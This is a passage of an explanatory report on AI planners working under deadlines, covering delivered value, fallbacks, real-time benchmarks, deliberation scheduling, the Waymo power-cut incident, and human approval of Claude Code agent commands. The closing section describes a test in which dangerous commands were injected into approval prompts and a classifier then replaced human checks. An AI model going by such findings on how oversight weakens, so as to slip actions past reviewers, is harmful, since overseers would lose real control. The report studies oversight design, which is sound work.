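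The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker guarantee than "minimal risk". *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some systems may rely on a person to take over, while others must manage without one. A system that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. This second fallback addresses the main weakness of handing over to a person, which is that the person may not respond.

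Specifying where the vehicle may stop is harder. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE noted in comments on a draft of the rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a case in which it reached that condition in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place to stop. Under that wording, a car that made a controlled stop on a railway crossing could have counted as a success.

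## What deliberation delivers when late answers are discarded

Benchmarks usually report the quality of a model's answers separately from how long they take. This can make a planner look better than it is, because when an answer misses its deadline, the overseer imposes the fallback and the answer's quality no longer matters. The relevant measure is delivered value, which is the value of the action the system carries out, whether that is the planner's answer or the fallback.

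Suppose the database's overseer always lets the planner search until minute 8. Repairs that arrive in time begin at minute 4 on average, so they are worth 100 − 12 = 88. If no repair arrives in time, the overseer switches to read-only mode at minute 8, which is then worth 16. If a share p of searches finish in time, the delivered value is 88p + 16(1 − p), which exceeds the 40 units from an immediate switch only if p is above one third. Under this policy, a planner that always finds a perfect repair but takes too long in three quarters of emergencies is worse than no planner.

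### Why two averages are not enough

An operator might estimate what a planner delivers by multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. Barazandeh and colleagues show when this estimate is wrong. They measure an answer's value as its gain over the fallback, so an answer that agrees with the fallback has no value, however quickly it arrives.

Let π be the share of answers that are valid, meaning that the software can use them. For a valid answer, let T be 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late, and let v be its gain over the fallback. The product predicts a gain of π E[T] E[v], where E stands for an average over valid answers. The system actually gains π E[Tv], because a late answer contributes nothing. The difference is

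B = π E[T] E[v] − π E[Tv] = −π Cov(T, v).

The covariance, Cov(T, v), measures whether on-time answers tend to be worth more or less than late ones. To put it in simpler terms, let t be the on-time share of valid answers, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of on-time and late answers. Then E[v] = t·v_on + (1 − t)·v_late and E[Tv] = t·v_on, which gives

B = π t (1 − t)(v_late − v_on).

Suppose every answer is valid and half arrive on time. On-time answers gain 0.05 on average and late ones 0.35, so the average gain across all answers is 0.2. Multiplying this by the on-time rate gives a predicted gain of 0.1. But the system discards late answers, so it gains only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. The error is 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075, which matches the formula's 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3.

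The error is zero if all answers are on time or all are late, and for a given gap in value it is largest when half are late. It is also zero if late answers are worth the same as on-time ones. That is unlikely with a language model, because it tends to take longest on the decisions where a quick answer or the fallback would be wrong.

### Thinking against a 2.1-second deadline

Barazandeh and colleagues measured the error on the simulated optical-fibre samples described earlier and on quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor particles. The model saw one, three or five noisy measurements of each sample, then accepted or rejected it. The simulated process had only 42 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the exact chance p that a sample was good. Rejecting the sample was the fallback, and accepting it gained 2p − 1 over that.

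Claude Haiku 5.5 either answered directly (fast mode) or chose how much to think first (thinking mode). In a preliminary study without deadlines, thinking reduced the average loss from poor decisions from 0.268 to 0.057. Higher effort settings added delay but no detectable improvement. In a second study with enforced deadlines, thinking's advantage over fast mode was 0.123 with a 60-second limit and 0.005 with a 2.1-second limit.

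The second study collected a new answer for each deadline, so the short deadline might have changed what the model answered as well as which answers counted. For the main study, the researchers therefore collected one fast and one thinking answer for each of 1,200 new decisions, with a 60-second limit. They used the recorded arrival times to work out which answers a 2.1-second deadline would have discarded.

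| At a 2.1-second deadline | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average gain of on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain of late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Gain predicted by the product | 0.0483 | 0.0470 |
| Gain delivered | 0.0485 | 0.0230 |

Thinking mode's late answers were worth about five times as much as its on-time ones. The product was almost equal for the two modes, but thinking delivered less than half as much as fast mode. The product overstated thinking's advantage by 0.0241 per decision (95 percent confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317). The researchers calculated these predictions within groups of similar decisions, then averaged them. A single product for all 1,200 decisions would have predicted 0.0726 for thinking, about three times what it delivered.

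In thinking mode, 96 percent of the on-time answers used no thinking tokens, and no answer with more than 150 thinking tokens met the deadline. When the model used over 400 thinking tokens, its average gain was 0.53, roughly ten times what it gained when it used none. This doesn't prove that thinking produced the extra value, since the decisions that took longest may also have offered the most to gain.

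When the researchers repeated the study on 300 new decisions, the product again overstated thinking's advantage, by 0.0191. But the ranking of the two modes reversed. Fast mode had delivered 0.025 more than thinking in the first study, while thinking delivered 0.025 more in the second, a difference within the margin of error. The evidence that the product overstates thinking's advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing either mode at this deadline. The choice was clearer with 6 seconds allowed, when thinking delivered 0.123 and fast mode 0.050 in the first study.

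The model was not told about the shorter deadlines and might have answered differently if it had been. In a later check on Haiku's thinking mode and the larger Claude Opus 5.5, stating the real deadline changed the delivered gain by at most 0.02, although the results could not rule out changes of up to 0.048.

#### When the fallback is unsafe

Whether the product overstates or understates thinking's advantage depends on the fallback. Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the system accepted a sample whenever an answer was late. With this fallback, the product understated the advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds, by 0.059 and 0.027 in the first study and by smaller amounts in the second. At 2.1 seconds, the direction of the error differed between the two studies.

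This may be because, in thinking mode, the model typically took 2.0 seconds to reject a sample and 4.6 seconds to accept one. An answer can add value only if it differs from the fallback. A fallback of rejecting therefore leaves only acceptances, which tend to be late, while a fallback of accepting leaves only rejections, more of which are on time.

The unsafe fallback also made lateness much more harmful. In the first study, it increased thinking's shortfall against fast mode at 2.1 seconds from 0.025 to 0.222. An operator who changes a fallback should therefore recalculate the planner's delivered value, even if the planner's answers and speed stay the same.

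### Choosing a model for a deadline

Barazandeh and colleagues also compared four models on 480 decisions. They chose equal numbers of easy cases, where two simple rules were both right, conflicting cases, where only one was right, and hard cases, where neither was. The table shows the average gain delivered by each deadline. An exact calculation would have gained 0.476.

| Model and mode | 2.1 s | 4 s | 10 s | 60 s | Cost of 1,000 answers |
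|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, fast | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 | $0.26 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 | $0.37 |
| Sonnet 5.5, fast | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 | $5.23 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 | $18.51 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking, accelerated | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 | $38.14 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 | $52.02 |

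Standard Opus was close to the exact calculation when it had a minute, but delivered the least benefit of any model at 2.1 seconds. It chose the right action in 88 percent of hard cases, but its typical response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy cases to 7.8 on hard ones. No model gained more than 0.044 on hard cases at 2.1 seconds, so the deadline removed nearly all the benefit where good judgement mattered most. The table gives hard cases far more weight than they would have in ordinary use, where they would make up only 2.5 percent of decisions.

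At 2.1 seconds, Sonnet's extra gain over Haiku's fast mode justified its higher price if a good sample was worth more than about 2.7 cents.

An operator who used the product to choose between these models would usually have done no worse. The researchers made the choice on half of the decisions and tested it on the other half. The two ways of estimating value led to different results in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of those differences could be distinguished from chance. The product can therefore pick the right model while badly misstating the value that model will deliver. An overseer also needs an accurate estimate of that value, because it has to compare further deliberation with the fallback.

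### Busy servers and paired requests

A planner's on-time rate also depends on how busy its server is. Barazandeh and colleagues sent bursts of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B and found that a heavier load left time for fewer tokens per answer. The share of thinking answers that were valid and arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2 percent with 8 requests in a burst to 1.4 percent with 56. The average time for a thinking answer rose from 39 to 87 seconds, and slower generation accounted for about 38 of the 48 extra seconds.

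The fast answers were seven tokens long and always arrived in time, after an average of 2.6 seconds under the light load and 14.2 seconds under the heavy one. Fast mode delivered 0.281 per decision under both loads. Under the light load, thinking delivered only 0.194, even though its answers were slightly better. Under the heavy load, it delivered about zero, the same as rejecting every sample.

These bursts were a stress test on 36 fixed decisions. In simulations of up to 56 laboratories working normally with thinking turned off, one graphics processor handled the load. But emergencies may well produce bursts. If a network fault sets off alarms in fifty databases at once, and fifty agents start thinking on the same server, completion rates measured on quiet days will greatly overstate how many finish on time.

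#### Asking for both answers

One remedy is to request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time. The overseer uses the thinking answer if it arrives by the deadline and the fast answer if it doesn't. It imposes the fallback only if neither is ready. The fast requests should remain useful on a busy server. When Barazandeh and colleagues switched 42 background requests from fast to thinking mode, other fast answers took only 0.15 seconds longer.

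The researchers first applied the rule to recorded answers from Haiku. They compared it with whichever single mode had done better at each deadline. This is a demanding standard because an operator would not know the better mode in advance. Averaged over five deadlines, the paired requests gained 0.0077 per decision. At 2.1 seconds they delivered 0.052, compared with 0.035 for the better mode. At 10 and 60 seconds they gained nothing because almost every thinking answer was on time. The paired requests cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone.

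A live test on 600 new decisions, with deadlines of 2.1 and 4 seconds, was inconclusive. The estimated gain was 0.0125, but the 95 percent interval (−0.0008 to 0.0233) includes zero. The method may still make sense when tokens are cheap and the fallback is poor.

It also assumes that waiting does no harm before the deadline, because the overseer holds the fast answer in reserve until then. In the database example, holding a fast repair plan for five minutes would lose 15 units. The overseer should wait only if the slower plan is likely to be more than 15 units better.

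### When the world moves while the model thinks

In many tasks, the situation changes while the model deliberates, so an answer can be out of date without missing any formal deadline. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 30 web tasks and 20 games of this kind. In one task, the model has to win a live auction without going over a price limit. In another, it steers a moving snake towards apples. The model receives a screenshot once a second, skips any it could not process in time, and waits by default if it fails to produce a valid action.

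Each task ran under three clocks. One stopped while the model was thinking. Another ran in real time, including any delays on the provider's servers. The third advanced one simulated second for every 64 tokens, so that a slow server would not count against a model.

With the clock stopped, Claude Opus 5 at high effort completed 70 percent of the tasks. In real time it completed 14 percent, and its average over three runs was 12.7 percent. It completed 30 percent on the token clock, so slow servers explain only part of the drop. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70 percent to 24 percent in real time and 34 percent on the token clock. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 44 percent in its best real-time run, but only 36 percent in all three runs.

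A higher effort setting helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was stopped, but in real time it had a mixed effect on their success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.0% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% | 12.7% |
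| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Higher effort helped three models by at most 1.3 percentage points and hurt six by 2.7 to 7.3 points. With only 50 tasks, differences of two or three points may be due to chance, so the larger losses are stronger evidence. Kimi K3 did worse with high effort in real time but better on the token clock, where its success rate rose from 24 to 36 percent. This suggests that its extra thinking would have helped on a faster server.

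Faster generation helps some models much more than others. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30 percent of the tasks at 32 tokens per simulated second, 56 percent at 128, and 62 percent when thinking took no time. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 54 and 60 percent throughout.

Speed alone was not enough either, as OpenAI Decisions, which picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing text, responded in 1.1 seconds on average but succeeded about 9 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, one of the tested models, identify the main cause of each failure. Of the failures it could classify, it attributed 19 percent to thinking for too long, 13 percent to acting when the model should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9 percent to missing a change in the situation. In a board game with a 10-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit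 but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds to make its first move.

In tests with 27 people, participants succeeded in 72 percent of attempts at the games, compared with 32 percent for the best model. On the web tasks they succeeded in only 7 percent, compared with 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A person may therefore be a good fallback for steering around an obstacle but a poor one for working through unfamiliar rules under time pressure.

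An earlier benchmark, *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness in everyday office tasks. It simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, where messages arrive and appointments change while the model is thinking. In one time-sensitive task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The scoring program checks that each action falls within a permitted period, so acting too early is also a mistake. GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, 42 percent, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Although GPT-5 is now an old model, the results of Realtime-Bench suggest that later models still have this weakness.

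### A fast and a slow reasoner together

Paired requests keep the two answers separate until the deadline. AgileThinker, a system from *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), instead lets a fast language model use a slow one's unfinished work. The two models run side by side, and the slow one keeps working on a long-term plan. Near the end of each time step, the fast one looks at the current situation, reads what the slow one has written so far, and chooses an action.

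The tests used the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that measure time by the number of tokens the agent generates. The agent crosses a busy road in one, steers a snake in another, and cooks with a partner in the third. If it has no action ready at the end of a step, the game applies a default, which keeps the game going but is not a safe fallback. The cook stands still, but the snake and the player on the road keep moving in the same direction, possibly into a wall or a car.

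DeepSeek-V3, the fast reasoner, scored 0.89 on its own in easy games, but its score fell to 0.15 as they became harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Time pressure had the largest effect on DeepSeek-R1, the slow reasoner, on its own. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when the researchers reduced each step from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

The fast reasoner needed enough time to use the plan, but with too much it was idle while the slow reasoner was still producing useful ideas. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in the road game and 2,000 in the other two.

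The advantage held when the researchers replaced the token clock with a real one.

| Game | Fast alone | Slow alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Each step in this test lasted six minutes, far longer than in any ordinary game, so the result is more relevant to an agent with several minutes to repair a database than to one steering a vehicle. The method also requires access to the slow model's reasoning as it is generated. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek models partly because the main commercial providers do not offer this access.

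### Training a model against a moving clock

AgileThinker's designers decide how to divide time between its two reasoners. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single model to decide when to act. They used Qwen3-4B and two games, Snake and Frogger. Each game moved on after a set number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move.

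The training had three main features. The model practised in games that kept moving while it thought. It received each new game state in the middle of its reasoning, so it could revise its decision. The games also sped up over the course of training, starting at a slow 1,600 tokens per step. At 50 tokens per step, a model trained only on paused games scored 0.02 on the Snake tasks used in training. Practice in moving games raised the score to 0.55, adding new states during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and adding the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. On a Snake task not used in training, the gradual speed-up added only 0.03 at the same speed, for a final score of 0.60.

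The training also changed how the model failed. The table shows the results at 50 tokens per step on an unfamiliar Frogger task, in which the frog must cross the road and return.

| Training method | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a bad move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving games with a fixed limit on thinking | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| The new method | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

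A fixed limit prevented late moves but led to poor ones. The new method improved decisions but allowed some late moves, which is the trade-off an overseer has to make. With 400 tokens per step, the fixed limit won slightly more games (97.2 percent versus 94.6 percent), so the new method's more elaborate training helped mainly under time pressure.

Schneider and colleagues also built a version of AgileThinker, which earned an average of only 18 percent of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks. This does not contradict the earlier results, because their version used a small model trained on paused games, and their slowest test allowed 400 tokens per step, a tenth of what the Real-Time Reasoning Gym allows at its fastest setting.

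The method requires designers to control the speed of the training environment, which they cannot do in the physical world, and the evidence so far comes from one small model in simple games. In Frogger, the fallback for a late answer was to leave the frog where it was. A model that has learned how much lateness matters under one fallback may think for too long, or not long enough, if an operator later installs a different one.

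### Assumed delays and measured ones

All of these systems depend on knowing how long thinking takes. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tests a "deadline gate" that blocks planning methods that are too slow. The simulated agent manages a local electricity network with 40 households and asks some of them to use less power when the network is close to overload. It can follow a fixed plan, revise the plan after each step, divide the problem by area, or search through several complete plans.

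Without the gate, the agent divided the problem by area, and nine planning steps per simulated day were late when the deadline was 2 or 4 seconds. The gate switched the agent to step-by-step revision at the 2-second deadline and to a small search at 4 seconds, and no steps were late. But the researchers had assumed a planning time for each method, and the gate checked those same times against the deadline, so it could hardly fail. The test shows that the gate works as designed, but it doesn't show that the gate would prevent late plans on a real network.

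The study also found that a simple rule did as well as a learned one. After the main analysis, the researchers trained a program to choose among the methods that fitted the deadline. On average, its choices were 29.0 points worse than the best possible choice on the study's scale. A rule that used search if its assumed 5.5 seconds fitted, and step-by-step revision otherwise, was 28.7 points worse. An earlier version of the program, which did not first exclude methods too slow for the deadline, was 90.7 points worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from respecting the deadline. In the games described earlier, by contrast, learned controllers beat every fixed search time.

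Real response times varied much more than the assumed ones. When de Curtò and de Zarzà timed the agent's language model, Llama 3.3 70B, on a shared server, half of the responses took less than 2.5 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 23.7 seconds. A gate that relied on the typical time would approve this model for a 4-second deadline, and its answers would regularly be late. The researchers suggest using the probability of finishing in time instead.

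Token clocks have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between tokens and running time on DeepSeek's service, which supports using tokens to compare designs. But on Barazandeh and colleagues' busy server, only 1.4 percent of thinking answers were on time, compared with the 11 percent predicted from average speeds. Froger and colleagues kept outages and rate limits from affecting their simulated clock, which makes comparisons between models fairer, but a deployed agent has to meet its deadline despite such delays.

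Some of the delay occurs before the model receives a request. In one of Barazandeh and colleagues' tests, the clock started when a measurement became available instead of when the software sent the request. Preparing and spacing out the requests typically took 4.6 seconds, so at a 2.1-second deadline at least 96.5 percent of answers were late in both modes, and a faster model would not have helped.

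The simulations are good evidence that a model's performance without a deadline can greatly overstate its performance under one, since the effect appeared in laboratory decisions, web tasks and games. But we can't infer the on-time rate or the delivered value for a particular deployment from them. Most of the simulations also give the agent a known goal and an immediate score, and they do not measure how half-finished changes can weaken a fallback.

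Operators can measure delivered value from their own records if they log each answer's arrival time, the action the system took and the result of that action. To find out how much value is lost to the deadline, they also need to know what the discarded answers were worth. Barazandeh and colleagues could calculate this exactly, but operators of a real database would have to let some stopped searches finish on a copy, as suggested earlier.

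## Sharing time and attention among several planners

If two databases are filling up at once and a single processor runs both planners, the overseer must decide which planner runs each minute, as well as when to stop. Researchers call this deliberation scheduling, the division of limited thinking time among tasks with different deadlines. The same problem arises when the scarce resource is an engineer's attention.

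Suppose task A is due at minute 4, and successive minutes of thinking about it gain 10, 6, 3 and 1. Task B is due at minute 2 and gains 8 and 7. These gains are measured over each task's fallback, so a task with a good fallback gets lower priority. An overseer that always chose the largest immediate gain would give minute 1 to A, minute 2 to B and the last two minutes to A, for a total of 10 + 8 + 6 + 3 = 27. It would miss the gain of 7 from B's second minute because it spent minute 1 on work for A that could have waited.

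Boddy and Dean published a better procedure in 1994. It starts at the last deadline and works backward, giving each interval to the task with the largest marginal gain among those not yet due, as described in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019).

| Minute | Next gain from A | Next gain from B | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | none, already due | A |
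| 3 | 6 | none, already due | A |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | B |

The total is 31. The overseer then runs the tasks in order of deadline, with B in the first two minutes and A in the last two. The reordering doesn't change the total, because a task's gain depends only on how much time it gets before it is due.

Finishing the most urgent task first would also have produced a total of 31 here, but that rule can waste time on an urgent task with little left to gain. If B's second minute were worth only 2, the backward procedure would give B one minute and A three, for a total of 27, while finishing B first would total 26.

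The procedure works only if every task has diminishing returns. Suppose B gained nothing in its first minute and 15 in its second. Working backward, the overseer would compare B's 0 with A's 3, give all four minutes to A and gain 20. Giving each task two minutes would have gained 31. Without diminishing returns, the scheduling problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

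### When one success is enough

Sometimes several planners work on the same problem and the overseer needs only one of them to succeed. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can reach the airport by taxi or by bus. The bus plan is useless unless the planner completes it before the bus leaves. Dividing time equally can mean that no plan is finished in time. If two plans each need five more minutes of work and both expire in six, the planner can finish only one and should drop the other.

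In this model, one processor runs n planners. M_i(t) is the probability that planner i finishes using at most t minutes of processor time, and a second distribution describes when its plan expires. The expiry time may stay uncertain until the plan is complete, since it may become clear only at the last step that the plan depends on a particular bus. A planner may also finish without finding a solution. The aim is to maximise the chance that at least one planner produces a plan before that plan expires.

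With known deadlines and planners that always produce a solution when they finish, the chance that all of them fail is the product of the terms 1 − M_i(t_i), where t_i is the time planner i receives before its deadline. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each planner contributes

v_i(t_i) = −ln(1 − M_i(t_i)),

and the overseer can add these up like the gains of tasks A and B. Boddy and Dean's procedure then works if v_i has diminishing returns, which amounts to a completion rate that never rises. The first database search described earlier meets this condition, with rates of 20, 12, 7, 4 and 3 percent. The second doesn't, because its rate jumps from 2 to 30 percent in the fourth minute.

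Shperberg and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with known deadlines, though the best policy in that case is a fixed timetable that runs each planner in a single block, in order of deadline. With uncertain deadlines, the overseer may do better by adapting the schedule as it learns how long each planner takes. In one of their examples, everything must be over by minute 4. The first plan works half the time, and it takes two minutes in nine cases out of ten and one minute in the rest. Of two backup plans, one needs two minutes and works half the time, and the other needs three minutes and works 60 percent of the time. If the first plan takes two minutes, only the faster backup fits. If it takes one, the overseer can use the slower, more reliable backup instead. Adapting in this way raises the chance of success only from 75 to 75.5 percent.

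Since exact solutions take too long, the researchers proposed a greedy rule. For each planner, the overseer finds the stretch of further work, e, with the highest value of

−ln(1 − f(e)) / e,

where f(e) is the chance of a timely solution if the planner gets the next e minutes to itself. It runs the planner with the highest value for one step and then recalculates. The full rule has another term that favours early deadlines, but it worked best in their tests with that term set to zero.

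Suppose the two database searches are rival attempts to repair the same database and share a processor. The first planner scores 0.22 at the start, 0.13 after one minute and 0.07 after two, the last based on its 7 percent completion rate for the next minute. The second planner has a 34 percent chance of success over four minutes, which gives it a score of 0.10, so the overseer should switch to it after the first planner's two minutes. Together the two have a 54 percent chance of finding a repair by minute 6. An overseer that compared only completion rates for the next minute would stay with the first planner, because its rate is 7 percent and the second's is 2 percent. The greedy rule ignores losses from delay and the value of the fallback, so the overseer still has to apply the single-planner stopping rule to the resulting schedule.

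Shperberg and colleagues tested the rule on four families of problems with 2 to 100 planners. One family came from a real planning program working on factory logistics. The table gives the average share of attempts that produced a timely plan.

| Method | Known deadlines | Uncertain deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 82% | 73% |
| Backward procedure | 78% | 41% |
| Most promising planner first | 58% | 45% |
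| Random choice | 35% | 41% |
| Equal turns | 33% | 39% |

When its assumptions of known deadlines and diminishing returns held, the backward procedure succeeded 99 percent of the time with 100 planners, compared with 81 percent for the greedy rule. It had no such advantage when deadlines were uncertain. Giving planners equal turns worked poorly because a planner often produces no result if it gets only a little time.

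The researchers could compute the optimum only for some two-planner problems, where the greedy rule came within 3 to 7 percentage points of it. They also reported each method at its best settings, which an operator would not know in advance.

### Robots with several outline plans

A robot must both finish planning and carry out the plan before its deadline, and it may not know how long either will take. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a cook who needs a pot and has 15 minutes to serve a meal. One pot is nearby under a stack of dishes, and another is far away but easy to pick up. The robot has several outline plans like these and must work out detailed movements for one of them. It learns how long a movement takes to perform only after planning it.

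Two outlines may share a step, so planning that step advances both. In the paper's example, 5 minutes remain, and any step is equally likely to take 1 minute or 10 to carry out. One outline has a single step that takes 3 minutes to plan, so it succeeds half the time. Two other outlines begin with the same step, which takes either 1 or 4 minutes to plan, and each has a different second step that takes 1 minute to plan. The best policy is to spend the first minute planning the shared step. If that minute produces a movement that takes only 1 minute to carry out, the robot tries the two possible second steps in turn. Otherwise, it still has just enough time for the single-step outline. This policy raises the chance of success from 50 to 56 percent.

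The problem is again NP-hard, even if the robot knows how long every movement takes. The researchers' practical method, DP_Rerun, estimates each outline's chance of success if it received all the remaining time. It works on the outline with the highest estimate for one time step, then updates the estimates and chooses again. The researchers compared DP_Rerun with a version that chose only once and with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of choices. The table gives the share of 100 runs that met the deadline, first as an average over five small problems, then for two simulated robot tasks.

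| Method | Small problems | Crossing offices | Moving kitchen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 82% | 25% | 15% |
| DP_Rerun | 78% | 48% | 53% |
| Choose once | 63% | 43% | 47% |
| Shortest average time | 56% | 43% | 48% |
| Equal turns | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained by trial and error | 45% | 42% | 10% |

Reconsidering helped most when an outline could stall. On two of the small problems, the choose-once version succeeded about a third of the time and DP_Rerun about two thirds. Reconsidering also makes sense when a planner overruns its usual time, since each minute without a result is further evidence of a bad run. On the robot tasks, the margins of error were about 9 percentage points, so the lead over the two simpler model-based rules may be due to chance.

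Tree search did best on small problems and badly on large ones. It took an average of 21 seconds on the office task and 45 seconds on the kitchen task to decide what to think about. The comparison gave every method ample time for these decisions, but an overseer with a real deadline would have to subtract that time from the planner's. This favours DP_Rerun, which made its decisions almost instantly on the small problems.

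### Agents that share one person

A processor can switch between planners every second, but a person answers one question at a time and may be away. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. An agent can search old records for the fact, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, the person is available with probability a and, if available, answers at most one question. Each unfinished task loses value every period at a rate called its weight.

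Wang and colleagues proved that no urgency score computed for each task separately always identifies which waiting question a person should answer first. In their example, task A has a weight of 4 and a 75 percent chance that its agent can find the missing fact by itself. Task B has a weight of 1 and a 10 percent chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, with a weight of 0.5 and no chance that its agent can find the answer, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because A's agent will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer C.

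The model also puts a price on attention. If two agents can do nothing but wait for answers, the one that comes second waits an extra 1/a periods on average, so sharing the person costs the pair

min(w_i, w_j) / a,

where w_i and w_j are the weights. For weights of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the price is 2. The researchers' policy calculates such prices for every pair of tasks, including those whose agents can still search, and adds them up to estimate the cost of each decision. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the optimum. A policy that ignored the effect of each question on other agents cost slightly more with four tasks, but with 48 tasks the pairwise policy saved 12 percent against it.

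When the person's time is scarce, agents should do more for themselves. In a test with GPT-6.1 Sol agents making purchases, a search cost 1.5 units and succeeded 24 percent of the time. Searching was not worthwhile for a single agent, but it was with four, because a successful search also freed the person to help the others. Under the pairwise policy, agents asked 3.0 questions per group of four tasks instead of 4.0, and the total cost fell by 11 percent on average. The test covered only ten groups and the results varied widely, but the model had predicted a similar saving of 9 percent.

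An agent with other work to do should often ask early, keep working, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, even if this means asking more questions. In one calculation, the option to withdraw raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50 to 75 percent, but it still improved the overall result because the task finished sooner.

The model leaves out deadlines, fallbacks and the possibility that the person answers incorrectly, all of which matter in an emergency.

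### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a taxi may also request a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some responses came late, and the waiting taxis added to the congestion.

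The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes the consequences more fully in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, its report on a March 2026 city hearing. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

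When one car meets a dark signal, a short wait for confirmation causes little disruption, and Waymo reports that the arrangement had worked in smaller power cuts. It failed when a larger one left hundreds of cars needing confirmation at once. Staying put also became a worse fallback as more cars did it, because each stopped car made it harder for the others and for emergency vehicles to get through. Eventually Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

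Waymo then changed when its cars ask for help, beginning an update that tells them about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". It also said it would revise its emergency procedures. At the hearing, the company described more training for its emergency-line staff and a system for triaging problems. The Transportation Authority reports that Waymo's representatives would not disclose how many remote operators it has per car. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests the service could now handle.

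Fewer requests mean shorter queues but also fewer human checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a confirmation changed what the car did, which Waymo's account doesn't include.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have approved most such requests in ordinary use. Until August 2026, the agent asked by default on every subscription plan before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93 percent of these prompts in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97 percent by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent presented for approval.

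Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands at any stage. On August 14, 2026, the classifier replaced the prompts as the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it makes the classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that each request makes the next answer less reliable as well as later,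 and Wang and colleagues' price of attention covers only the delay.

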